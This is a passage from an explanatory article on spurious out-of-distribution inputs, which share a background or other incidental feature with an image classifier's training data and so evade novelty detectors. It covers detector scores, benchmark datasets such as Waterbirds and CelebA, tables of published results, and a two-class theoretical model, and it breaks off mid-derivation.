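# Spurious out-of-distribution inputs that evade novelty detectors

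## What is a spurious out-of-distribution input, and how is a novelty detector meant to catch it?

A spurious out-of-distribution input shares some incidental feature with a classifier's training data but belongs to none of the classes the classifier learned. The standard example is a photograph of a boat on a lake, shown to a classifier trained only to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds in the training photographs were on water, so the classifier may well label the boat "waterbird" with high confidence. The example comes from *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021), the first formal treatment of the problem.

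A novelty detector is meant to catch such cases. It scores how familiar each input is and flags those that score below a threshold, so that a person or a cautious fallback can take over. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and inputs from any other distribution out-of-distribution (OOD). Here, OOD mostly has a narrower meaning: the input belongs to none of the training classes. Zhang and Ranganath (2023) argue in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* that most OOD inputs a deployed detector receives are like the boats on lakes, because anomalies and ordinary inputs tend to appear in the same places. For example, a camera on a factory floor photographs defective products against the same background as sound ones.

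### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters $w$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ compares the prediction for image $x_i$ with the label $y_i$, and it doesn't depend on which part of the image the prediction came from. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training set right. Telling a lake from a forest is also probably easier to learn than telling a tern from a warbler. The remaining 5% of images push the model to use the bird as well, but not to stop using the background, which is still good evidence about the label in the training data.

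In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with exactly these proportions. Their network, a standard image model, averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the birds on the wrong background, so it had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones.

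The true signal is whatever makes an input belong to its class, such as a bird's shape. A shortcut feature correlates with the label in training but isn't part of what the label means, such as a water background. Examples that break the usual pairing, such as waterbirds on land, form a minority group.

### The definition, and two things it excludes

Ming and colleagues treat each input as the output of a generating function $\tau$ with two ingredients:

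$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

Here $z_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the true signal (they call these features invariant), which depends on the label $y$. The environmental features $z_e$ depend on the environment $e$, meaning the setting in which the example arose. For a bird photograph, $z_{\text{inv}}$ covers the colour and the shape of the beak and claws, and $z_e$ covers the scenery. Let $\mathcal{Y}$ be the set of training labels and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of training environments. An OOD input takes its semantic content from some label $\bar{Y}$ outside $\mathcal{Y}$, and its setting decides which kind it is:

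- A spurious OOD input is $x = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_e)$ with $e$ in $\mathcal{E}$: a boat, on water of the kind the classifier saw in training.
- A non-spurious OOD input is $x = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_{\bar{e}})$ with $\bar{e}$ outside $\mathcal{E}$: a cat indoors.

Zhang and Ranganath make the same distinction without the generating function. An input is OOD if its label never occurred in training, and it is a "shared-nuisance" OOD input if its nuisance value (their term for the shortcut feature) did occur. Their name is arguably more exact, because neither definition requires the shortcut to have predicted anything. If half of each kind of bird in the training set were on water, water would not help predict the label, but a boat on a lake would still count. The correlation strength $r$ separately measures how well the shortcut predicts the label. For the birds, $r$ is the share of waterbirds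 on water and also the share of landbirds on land.

A waterbird photographed in a car park is a different problem, because the setting is new but the class is familiar. The classifier should still answer "waterbird", and work on domain shift aims to keep it accurate on such inputs. A detector meant to find inputs outside the classifier's scope should not flag the image just because of the car park.

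Some new classes are hard to detect because they look like the classes the model was trained on. A common test trains a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and shows it images from the related set CIFAR-100. A boat, by contrast, looks nothing like a duck, and only its surroundings are familiar. Some inputs are hard to detect for both reasons. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat on grass shown to a classifier of dogs, foxes and wolves that has learned to associate grass with one of them. The grass is familiar, and a cat also looks fairly similar to a fox.

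### Scores, thresholds and two error measures

A detector consists of a score $S$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It accepts $x$ as familiar if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Designers usually set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples. This fixes the rate of false alarms in advance, but not the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. FPR95 is that share at this threshold, so lower is better.

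Suppose a detector scores six birds at 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and five boats on water at 0.96, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. With only six birds, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all six, so the threshold is 0.60. Three of the five boats score above that, so FPR95 is 60%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that it equals the probability that a random ID input outscores a random OOD input. A coin-flip detector therefore gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Six ID birds and five OOD boats make 30 pairs. Two birds outscore the boat at 0.96, four outscore the boat at 0.85, five outscore the boat at 0.70, and all six outscore each of the other two boats. The birds win 23 of the 30 pairs, so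 the AUROC is about 77%.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs, so it can change much more than AUROC when one of their scores changes. Suppose the bird at 0.60 is a waterbird on land whose unusual background lowered its score. If it had scored 0.82, the threshold would rise to 0.80 and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 40%, while AUROC would rise only from 77% to 80%. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can therefore worsen detection in two ways, by raising the boats' scores and by lowering the minority group's.

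### The standard scores

Designing a detector is mostly a matter of choosing the score $S$. A neural classifier turns an input into a vector of internal features $\phi(x)$, usually taken from the last layer before the output. It then turns those features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that sum to one. Output-based scores use the logits or the probabilities, and feature-based scores use $\phi(x)$.

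The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Intuitively, a classifier should be less confident on inputs unlike its training data. Taken at face value, its probabilities are poor measures of confidence. For example, a handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But the score relies only on in-distribution inputs tending to get higher top probabilities than out-of-distribution ones.

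Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replace the probability with the negative of a quantity they call the free energy:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant, often 1. This score is high when at least one logit is large, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a two-class model gives logits (10, 2) for one image and (4, −4) for another, the gap is 8 and the top softmax probability is about 0.9997 in both cases, but the energy scores are about 10 and 4. Liu and colleagues show a real pair, one familiar image and one OOD image, with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Since the score is computed from the logits, it can replace the softmax score on an existing classifier, as in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests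 detectors on photographs of plant disease.

Feature-based scores measure distance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\hat{\mu}_c$ of each training class and a single covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$, which records how widely features spread around their class means. Their score uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

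$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x) - \hat{\mu}_c)^{\top} \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} (\phi(x) - \hat{\mu}_c)$$

The Mahalanobis detector treats an input as familiar if it lies close to some class, with distance weighted more heavily in directions where the training data vary little. Published "Mahalanobis" results come from more than one procedure. Lee and colleagues get their best results by combining scores from several layers. Zhang and Ranganath use only the last feature layer because combining layers requires OOD examples for tuning, and they cite this choice as one reason their numbers differ from those of Ming and colleagues.

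The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on a trained network's features and rejected it. They use the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example instead:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2}$$

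Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training feature vector to the input's, with all vectors scaled to length one. A familiar input has many training examples nearby, whatever shape the training vectors form. Larger tasks call for a larger $k$, and the experiments used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

All four of these are post-hoc detectors, which work on a classifier that someone has already trained. The remaining approach needs a model of its own. A density model $p_\theta$ estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the score is the log-likelihood:

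$$S_{\text{density}}(x) = \log p_\theta(x)$$

In the most literal reading of "out of distribution", improbable inputs are novel. Zhang and Ranganath call this the natural approach, although deep density models have done worse than chance on several image tasks.

### Three test beds

Measuring any of this requires a dataset in which the shortcut is known and, ideally, adjustable. Three such datasets have become standard. Some predate the detection problem, and they are still used for other purposes. For example, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses all three to test classifiers.

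Waterbirds is the dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made for the experiment above. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection that includes an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto backgrounds from Places, a large set of scene photographs. The water backgrounds were oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests. The training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. Ming and colleagues rebuilt it with $r$ set to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that the background cue ranged from useless to strong for the same birds.

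Their spurious OOD inputs for Waterbirds are scenes of land and water, again from Places, with no bird in them. In the notation of *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), the true-signal part of such an image is empty. This test differs slightly from the boat example, because a boat has unfamiliar features that a detector might pick up, while an empty lake differs from a training image only in lacking a bird. Results on one need not carry over to the other. Zhang and Ranganath also use birdless images and warn that Waterbirds results vary with the random seed that generates the dataset.

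CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with labels for attributes such as hair colour. The correlation between gender and hair colour was already in the photographs, not added by pasting. Ming and colleagues train a classifier to separate grey hair from other hair. Men make up 82.9% of the grey-haired images and women 82.9% of the rest, so gender is the shortcut. The spurious OOD inputs are bald men, who have the shortcut feature but no hair to classify. Zhang and Ranganath also use bald people as OOD inputs but follow the original task of Sagawa and colleagues, blond against not blond, in which blond men are the rare group (1,387 of 162,770 training images). Being male predicts "grey" in the first task and "not blond" in the second, so the two sets of CelebA results come from classifiers with different shortcuts.

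Coloured MNIST is entirely artificial. It adds colours that correlate with the digits to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ming and colleagues train on 0s and 1s only, with backgrounds in four colours. A 0 is usually on red or purple and a 1 on green or pink, and the spurious OOD inputs are other digits on those same colours. Of the three test beds, this one fits the formal definition most literally, because each OOD image contains an object of another class. Here $r$ is the probability of each colour separately, so 0.45 means that 90% of 0s are on one of their two colours, and 0.25 means no correlation. Zhang and Ranganath use only red and green, and their 0.9 means 90%.

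For comparison, each test bed also has non-spurious OOD inputs, such as photographs of house numbers for the bird and hair classifiers.

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and one known shortcut, which makes experiments on them clean but rather unrealistic. Zohrabi and colleagues consider both datasets too small and too artificial to settle much, and they note that CelebA's labels are noisy. They add UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car, and Animals MetaCoCo, which has 24 training classes and eight kinds of background. They also use Spurious ImageNet, which consists of real photographs of things like bird feeders or graffiti. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, consistently assign each of these images to a particular class even though the object that class is named after is absent.

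## How often do novelty detectors accept these inputs?

On photographs, a detector set to accept 95% of familiar inputs usually also accepts more than half of the spurious OOD inputs, and on some datasets nearly all of them. A detector that scored images at random would accept 95% of the spurious ones. The rate varies widely with the dataset, the score and the underlying network, and partly because of how researchers built the tests.

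### The first systematic test

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on each of their three test beds at several correlation strengths, with four runs per setting. They then used the energy score to score spurious and non-spurious OOD inputs. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The spurious figures include the standard deviation across the four runs, and the non-spurious figures are averages over three unrelated image collections.

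| Test bed | Correlation strength | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | r = 0.5 (none) | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 19.20 |
| | r = 0.7 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 37.35 |
| | r = 0.9 | 74.39 ± 12.50 | 51.32 |
| Coloured MNIST | r = 0.25 (none) | 5.40 ± 1.81 | 0.17 |
| | r = 0.35 | 13.50 ± 1.90 | 0.44 |
| | r = 0.45 | 30.45 ± 10.42 | 7.65 |
| CelebA | r = 0.7 | 70.18 ± 1.76 | 12.05 |
| | r ≈ 0.8 | 71.28 ± 4.12 | 13.94 |

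Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection. The coloured MNIST results support this, since the increase from 5.40% to 30.45% is nearly five times its standard error. On Waterbirds, single runs scatter by about 12 points and there are four runs per setting, so the increase from 59.89% to 74.39% is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size fairly often. The whole Waterbirds increase also occurs between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. On CelebA, the results at the two correlation strengths differ by about one point, which is well within the noise.

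The evidence is firmer that detection is already poor on Waterbirds at r = 0.5, where the background carries no information about the label. The detector still accepts about 60% of the birdless scenes. On this test bed, sharing a setting with the training data seems enough to get most such images past the detector, whether or not the setting predicts the label.

On Waterbirds, the correlation harmed the detection of non-spurious inputs more than that of spurious ones, even though a non-spurious input such as a house number has nothing in common with a lake. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, FPR95 on iSUN, a collection of scene photographs, rose from 19.69% to 43.22%, while AUROC barely changed, from 91.88% to 91.81%. This pattern would be expected if a few familiar images, probably birds on the wrong background, began to score very low and lowered the threshold for all inputs.

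Ming and colleagues checked which class the network assigned to the spurious inputs. On average it labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". It labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair". A two-class network must assign every input to one of its classes, so these figures would be about 50% if it labelled the inputs at random. The background is the obvious explanation for the scenes. The explanation for the bald men is a little less clear, because they are probably older than other celebrities on average, and grey hair is correlated with age as well as with being male.

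An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed any of this. The Waterbirds networks classified 94.7% to 96.9% of familiar images correctly, and the CelebA network classified 95.8% correctly.

### Five scores on the same networks

Ming and colleagues compared the energy score with four others, in case it was a bad choice. The maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance are standard scores. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score that rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before scoring it. The Gram score compares correlations between a network's feature channels with those for the training data. Each cell gives FPR95 in percent for spurious inputs, then for non-spurious ones.

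| Score | Coloured MNIST (r = 0.45) | Waterbirds (r = 0.7) | CelebA (r ≈ 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 42.99 / 3.15 | 74.68 / 47.53 | 83.70 / 22.60 |
| ODIN | 38.06 / 1.88 | 77.25 / 34.06 | 81.07 / 11.49 |
| Energy | 30.45 / 7.65 | 74.22 / 37.35 | 71.28 / 13.94 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.97 / 0.04 | 69.35 / 0.80 | 78.75 / 2.33 |
| Gram | 4.33 / 0.05 | 58.25 / 0.65 | 81.21 / 3.11 |

All five scores do far worse on spurious inputs than on non-spurious ones, on every dataset. The gap is most striking for the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds, which accepts 0.80% of the non-spurious inputs but 69.35% of the spurious ones, the empty scenes. Testing it only on non-spurious inputs would hide this failure.

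The two feature-based scores, Mahalanobis and Gram, clearly outperform the others on non-spurious inputs, but on spurious inputs their advantage is large only on coloured MNIST. On Waterbirds the Mahalanobis score beats the softmax score by about five points, but the energy score's results in the same experiment vary by 13 points from run to run, so the difference is weak evidence of a real advantage. On CelebA the Gram score is no better than ODIN. Ming and colleagues single out the Mahalanobis score as the most helpful on spurious inputs, but the Gram score beats it on two of the three datasets.

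### The replication

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the experiment with their own networks at correlation strengths of r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, averaging over five random seeds. They kept the training sets the same size at every strength, so a shortage of data can't explain any decline.

In their results, output-based detection of spurious inputs got worse as the correlation grew, and in some settings it fell to chance or below. Feature-based detection with the Mahalanobis distance changed much less with the correlation but was poor throughout. On Waterbirds it was sometimes worse than output-based detection even when the correlation was strong. In the table above, by contrast, the Mahalanobis score is at least as good as the softmax score everywhere.

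Zhang and Ranganath attribute the difference in numbers to their use of a single feature layer, their blond-hair version of CelebA and the random seed used to generate the Waterbirds images. A designer with no OOD examples for tuning would also have to use the single-layer version, so its results are more relevant in practice.

The two teams' results agree closely where they measured the same thing. For the energy score on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, Ming and colleagues got an AUROC of 80.98% and Zhang and Ranganath got 82.14%, with standard errors of about two points. The replication therefore confirms the main failure and, for output-based scores, the effect of correlation strength. It doesn't support switching to feature distances as a dependable remedy.

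### Eleven detectors on five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing eleven existing post-hoc detectors on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars, Animals MetaCoCo and Spurious ImageNet, with the strongest correlation available for each dataset. They took features from ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, after training it on ImageNet but not on the birds or faces. This choice affects the results because further training generally made detection worse.

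Seven of the detectors are new here. Maximum logit uses the largest raw logit, and KL matching compares the softmax output with a typical output for each class. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient computed from the network's output. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. ViM adds an extra logit that measures how far the features lie outside the region that training features occupy. Relative Mahalanobis corrects the Mahalanobis distance for the input's distance from the training data as a whole, and SHE compares the input with stored training features.

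The first six columns give AUROC on spurious inputs, in percent. The last two give the average FPR95 on spurious inputs and, for comparison, the average AUROC on non-spurious ones.

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | Urban-Cars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average | Average FPR95 | Non-spurious AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 61.9 | 88.4 | 80.8 |
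| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 61.3 | 88.9 | 81.6 |
| Maximum logit | 62.2 | 45.3 | 38.4 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 61.6 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| KL matching | 51.2 | 41.7 | 57.0 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 60.7 | 88.3 | 68.8 |
| GradNorm | 79.5 | 38.0 | 46.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 64.7 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| ReAct | 72.9 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 80.1 | 83.6 | 64.7 | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| ViM | 79.6 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 69.3 | 78.5 | 99.8 |
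| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 99.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 | 58.2 | 91.6 | 73.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.3 | 58.4 | 100.0 |
| SHE | 88.3 | 42.7 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 83.0 | 68.4 | 70.5 | 97.4 |

On average, nearest neighbours do best, at 80.3%, followed by the Mahalanobis distance at 72.2% and the softmax probability at 61.9%. However, the nearest-neighbour detector's results vary widely between datasets. It scores 98.6% on Waterbirds, where it accepts only 4.8% of the empty scenes. On CelebA it scores 54.5%, barely better than chance, and accepts 94.4% of the bald heads. Testing it on Waterbirds alone would therefore have given a misleading reason to deploy it.

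Many of the scores, including those of eight of the eleven detectors on CelebA, are below 50%, which is worse than guessing. On UrbanCars, the spurious inputs are scenes with a typical background and a typical nearby object but no car. The softmax probability scores 38.5% on this test, so a scene with no car gets a higher softmax probability than a photograph from the car classes about six times in ten.

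Feature distances also lose their advantage on the datasets with many classes. With 100 ImageNet classes, the softmax probability gets 83.1%, nearest neighbours 77.4% and the Mahalanobis distance 58.4%, the lowest of all. With 24 kinds of animal, softmax and nearest neighbours tie at 79.7%. Zohrabi and colleagues note this reversal. It suggests that some of the softmax score's poor reputation comes from two-class test beds, where the background alone can determine the prediction.

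A better network helps somewhat. Across ten pretrained networks, the softmax probability's average AUROC over the five datasets ranged from 61.1% with ResNet-18 to 72.0% with ConvNeXt-B, a more modern design. For nearest neighbours, the range was 77.7% to 86.1%. The detector that Zohrabi and colleagues propose did better than nearest neighbours with all ten networks, but its AUROC on CelebA with ResNet-50 was still only 61.6%.

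### Bird feeders without birds

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance, and often had added it themselves. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, instead searched for shortcuts in the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet. For each class, they split the features that support the prediction into components of variation. A person then looked at the ten most suspicious components and the training photographs that activated each one most, and marked the components that depicted something other than the class. This took about 45 seconds per class. Two people agreed on 322 such shortcuts, in 233 classes.

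The hummingbird class shows that even a weak correlation can mislead a classifier. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the class's training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. Measured by r, this correlation is far weaker than any in Waterbirds. But in the training set such feeders appear only in hummingbird photographs, so a feeder is nearly perfect evidence for the class. The classifiers label feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labeled some photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of the classes.

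Neuhaus and colleagues used these findings to build Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 real photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the shortcut but not the class. For each class, they compute an AUROC for how well the classifier's probability for that class separates the shortcut photographs from real test images of that class, then average over the 100 classes. This is much like evaluating a softmax detector that uses the probability of one class at a time.

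Stronger models score higher, but none comes close to 100%. ConvNeXt-L trained only on the standard ImageNet scored 80.3%, and the strongest model trained that way, VOLO-D5, scored 88.2%. ConvNeXt-L scored 91.0% after first training on the larger ImageNet, which has about 21,000 classes. This improvement makes sense because the larger dataset has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so the model was trained to distinguish them from hummingbirds and koalas. Models first trained on billions of captioned web images did not clearly do better, scoring 87.9% and 91.2%. Some classes, such as flagpole and bookshop, still scored poorly even with the extra training.

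These figures don't measure how often a random photograph of a bird feeder fools a classifier, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four chosen classifiers got wrong. They had also used one of those four to find the shortcuts, which partly explains why it has the lowest score, 63.0%. Comparisons between the other models are more informative than the absolute numbers.

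Models other than those Neuhaus and colleagues tested share the weakness. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a test on generated images, most of which contained one clear ImageNet class plus an added object from outside the 1,000 classes. The classifier often named a different class that wasn't in the picture. Its accuracy on generated images without the added object matched its usual accuracy, so image generation alone didn't explain the errors. Large transformer models such as ViT-L/16 were also strongly affected. These images aren't strictly spurious OOD inputs because they contain an ImageNet class, but a feature that can override a visible object should easily mislead the classifier when no such object is present.

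### Medical images

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) lists several shortcuts of the same kind in medical datasets. In a widely used collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear near benign lesions, while rulers and skin markers appear near malignant ones. In chest X-rays, pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts than in healthy patients.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that detectors catch an unfamiliar object more easily when its colour is close to that of the part of the image the classifier relies on. They trained skin-lesion classifiers on photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether 40 detection methods would flag photographs that had ink marks or colour charts. For the Mahalanobis score, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is closer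 to the colour of the lesions, than for black. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Anthony and colleagues tested this on seven benchmarks, including chest X-rays and photographs of factory parts, and trained each model with 25 random seeds. To check that colour was responsible, rather than something else about the red-ink photographs, they digitally recoloured the charts, turning reddish ones black and the others the colour of a lesion, and ran the detectors again. Most methods did significantly worse on colours unlike the lesion, and feature-based methods lost more than confidence-based ones. They attribute this to the colour differences lying along directions in which the training features already vary a lot, because scores such as the Mahalanobis distance give less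 weight to those directions. The effect is limited to objects that are hard to detect, and large colour charts were easy to detect in any colour.

This doesn't contradict the results on birds and faces, because the red ink is not a shortcut. The training data contained no ink, so the classifier couldn't have learned to connect ink with a diagnosis, and the photograph still contained a lesion to classify. The ink resembled the training data because it shared the colour of the true signal, the lesion. The medical counterpart of the boat would be a photograph of a band-aid on healthy skin, shown to a classifier trained mostly on band-aids next to benign lesions. Anthony and colleagues removed such objects from the training data, so their experiment doesn't directly test that case. They cite earlier work that compared images with and without an artefact and found that some artefacts produce predictions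 as confident as those on familiar images. They infer that an artefact correlated with one class will be harder to detect, as the results on the other test beds suggest.

### The mirror error

A detector that responds to the setting should also make the opposite mistake and flag familiar classes in unfamiliar settings. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, measured something close to this. They collected 31,807 photographs of 637 classes outside the standard 1,000. The photographs came from the larger ImageNet collection, so they show new objects but look much like the training data. They compared these with two sets of familiar classes in unfamiliar styles, one of artistic renditions and one of sketches. A detector of new classes should give the familiar classes higher familiarity scores, however they are drawn.

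The table gives the AUROC for telling familiar classes from the new ones, in percent, averaged over 13 networks.

| Score | Familiar classes as ordinary photographs | As renditions | As sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

All nine detectors that Yang and colleagues tested scored below 50% on both the renditions and the sketches. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a photograph of an unknown object as more familiar than a sketch of a known one about three times out of four. On ordinary photographs, the best of the newer detectors improved on the softmax probability by less than one point, although several had gained three to six points on an older benchmark whose photographs came from a different source. Yang and colleagues take this to mean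 that the newer methods were partly detecting the change of source.

Much smaller changes also affect the detectors. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's confidence that it was an ostrich fell only from nearly 100% to 98%. By the energy score, however, the original photograph ranked above 99% of the new-class images, and the zoomed one ranked above only 83.7% of them. With ViM and ReAct, the zoomed photograph ranked above only about 61%. Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, for which no image can be familiar. The detectors still flagged blurred images as new and passed noisy ones as familiar, so some of their sensitivity does not come from what a network has learned.

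Whether this counts as an error depends on what the detector is for. Some researchers want it to flag any input the classifier gets wrong, including a misclassified sketch. When Yang and colleagues also scored the detectors this way, the softmax probability's AUROC on renditions rose from 48.0% to 76.1%. Many of the renditions with low softmax probabilities were therefore ones the classifier had misclassified, and a warning about them would have been useful. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC rose only to 52.7%.

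Raising the threshold to catch more boats on lakes would also flag more waterbirds in car parks, because both errors come from a score that depends on the surroundings. It is less clear how often detectors would wrongly flag familiar objects if only the background changed, because a sketch differs from a photograph in every pixel.

### Are the test beds fair?

The empty scenes in Waterbirds could bias its results in either direction. They contain no unfamiliar object, such as a boat, that a detector might pick up, which should make them harder to detect. But the familiar birds are pasted cut-outs, while the empty scenes are unedited photographs. A detector could in principle separate the two by the pasted outlines, without using any features of the birds themselves, and this may partly explain the very high nearest-neighbour score on Waterbirds.

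Detectors also accept spurious inputs on coloured MNIST and Animals MetaCoCo, where the inputs do contain objects of other classes. On coloured MNIST, the energy score accepts 30% of the new digits at the strongest correlation. On Animals MetaCoCo, where each test holds out two animals and trains on the other 24, the softmax probability accepts 83.8% of the new animals. But the held-out animals also look like the training animals, so part of that figure is due to this resemblance and not to shared backgrounds.

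CelebA has a more basic problem. A bald man is not blond, so in the blond-hair task it is arguably correct for a classifier to answer "not blond" confidently and for a detector to accept the image. The grey-hair task is a fairer test in this respect, since "grey hair" is plainly wrong for a bald head. Label noise may matter too. The results of Zohrabi and colleagues hint at this, since on CelebA both their detector and nearest neighbours did better with a small sample of the training data than with all of it. The near-chance results in the blond task are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, and without CelebA most detectors' averages would be noticeably higher.

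Another objection is that the older benchmarks no longer challenge the newest kind of model. *SpurLens* (2025), which tests multimodal language models, excludes Waterbirds and CelebA because they were designed for image classifiers trained from start to finish on the data. A model that has never trained on Waterbirds has had no chance to learn its shortcut. Zohrabi and colleagues make the same point about detectors that compare an image with class names and need no training examples. Some of these exceed 98% AUROC on Waterbirds, but that is not evidence that they resist shortcuts. *SpurLens* instead uses photographs of everyday objects and scenes, including the 100 ImageNet classes that Neuhaus and colleagues chose.

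The test beds also don't measure how common spurious inputs are in practice. Zhang and Ranganath argue, without a count, that most anomalies turn up in familiar places. The photographs that Yang and colleagues collected may be the closest to a neutral sample, since they chose them for their new content and not to fool a detector. The softmax probability reached an AUROC of about 80% on those photographs. That is much better than the results on UrbanCars or CelebA, but it still means that the new object outscores the familiar one in about one of every five random pairs.

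## Why does a classifier's confidence follow the shortcut?

A classifier's confidence measures how strongly an input's features favour one known class over the others. A water background favours "waterbird" over "landbird" whether or not a bird is present, so the classifier can confidently label a photograph of an empty lake "waterbird". Ming and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified two-class problem.

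### A two-class model

Let the label $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $\eta$ be the share of waterbirds. Each image has true-signal features and environmental features (the scenery), and both follow Gaussian distributions whose averages depend on the label:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{inv}},\ \sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

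The true signal has the same average and spread in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary between environments. In the Waterbirds experiments the environments are water and land, but in this model the scenery differs between the two classes within each environment, so it is easier to picture an environment as a source of photographs, such as a coast or a marsh. The model comes from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), which uses it to study training methods that look for features with the same relation to the label everywhere.

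### The best classifier uses the scenery

Suppose the classifier sees a feature vector $\phi$ that is a linear mixture of the two kinds of features. Then $\phi$ is Gaussian too, with mean $y\,\mu_\Phi$ and covariance $\Sigma_\Phi$. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "waterbird" are the log prior odds plus the log ratio of the two class densities. The terms quadratic in $\phi$ are the same for both classes and cancel, which leaves

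$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid\phi)}{p(y=-1\mid\phi)} = 2\,\phi^\top \Sigma_\Phi^{-1}\mu_\Phi + \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

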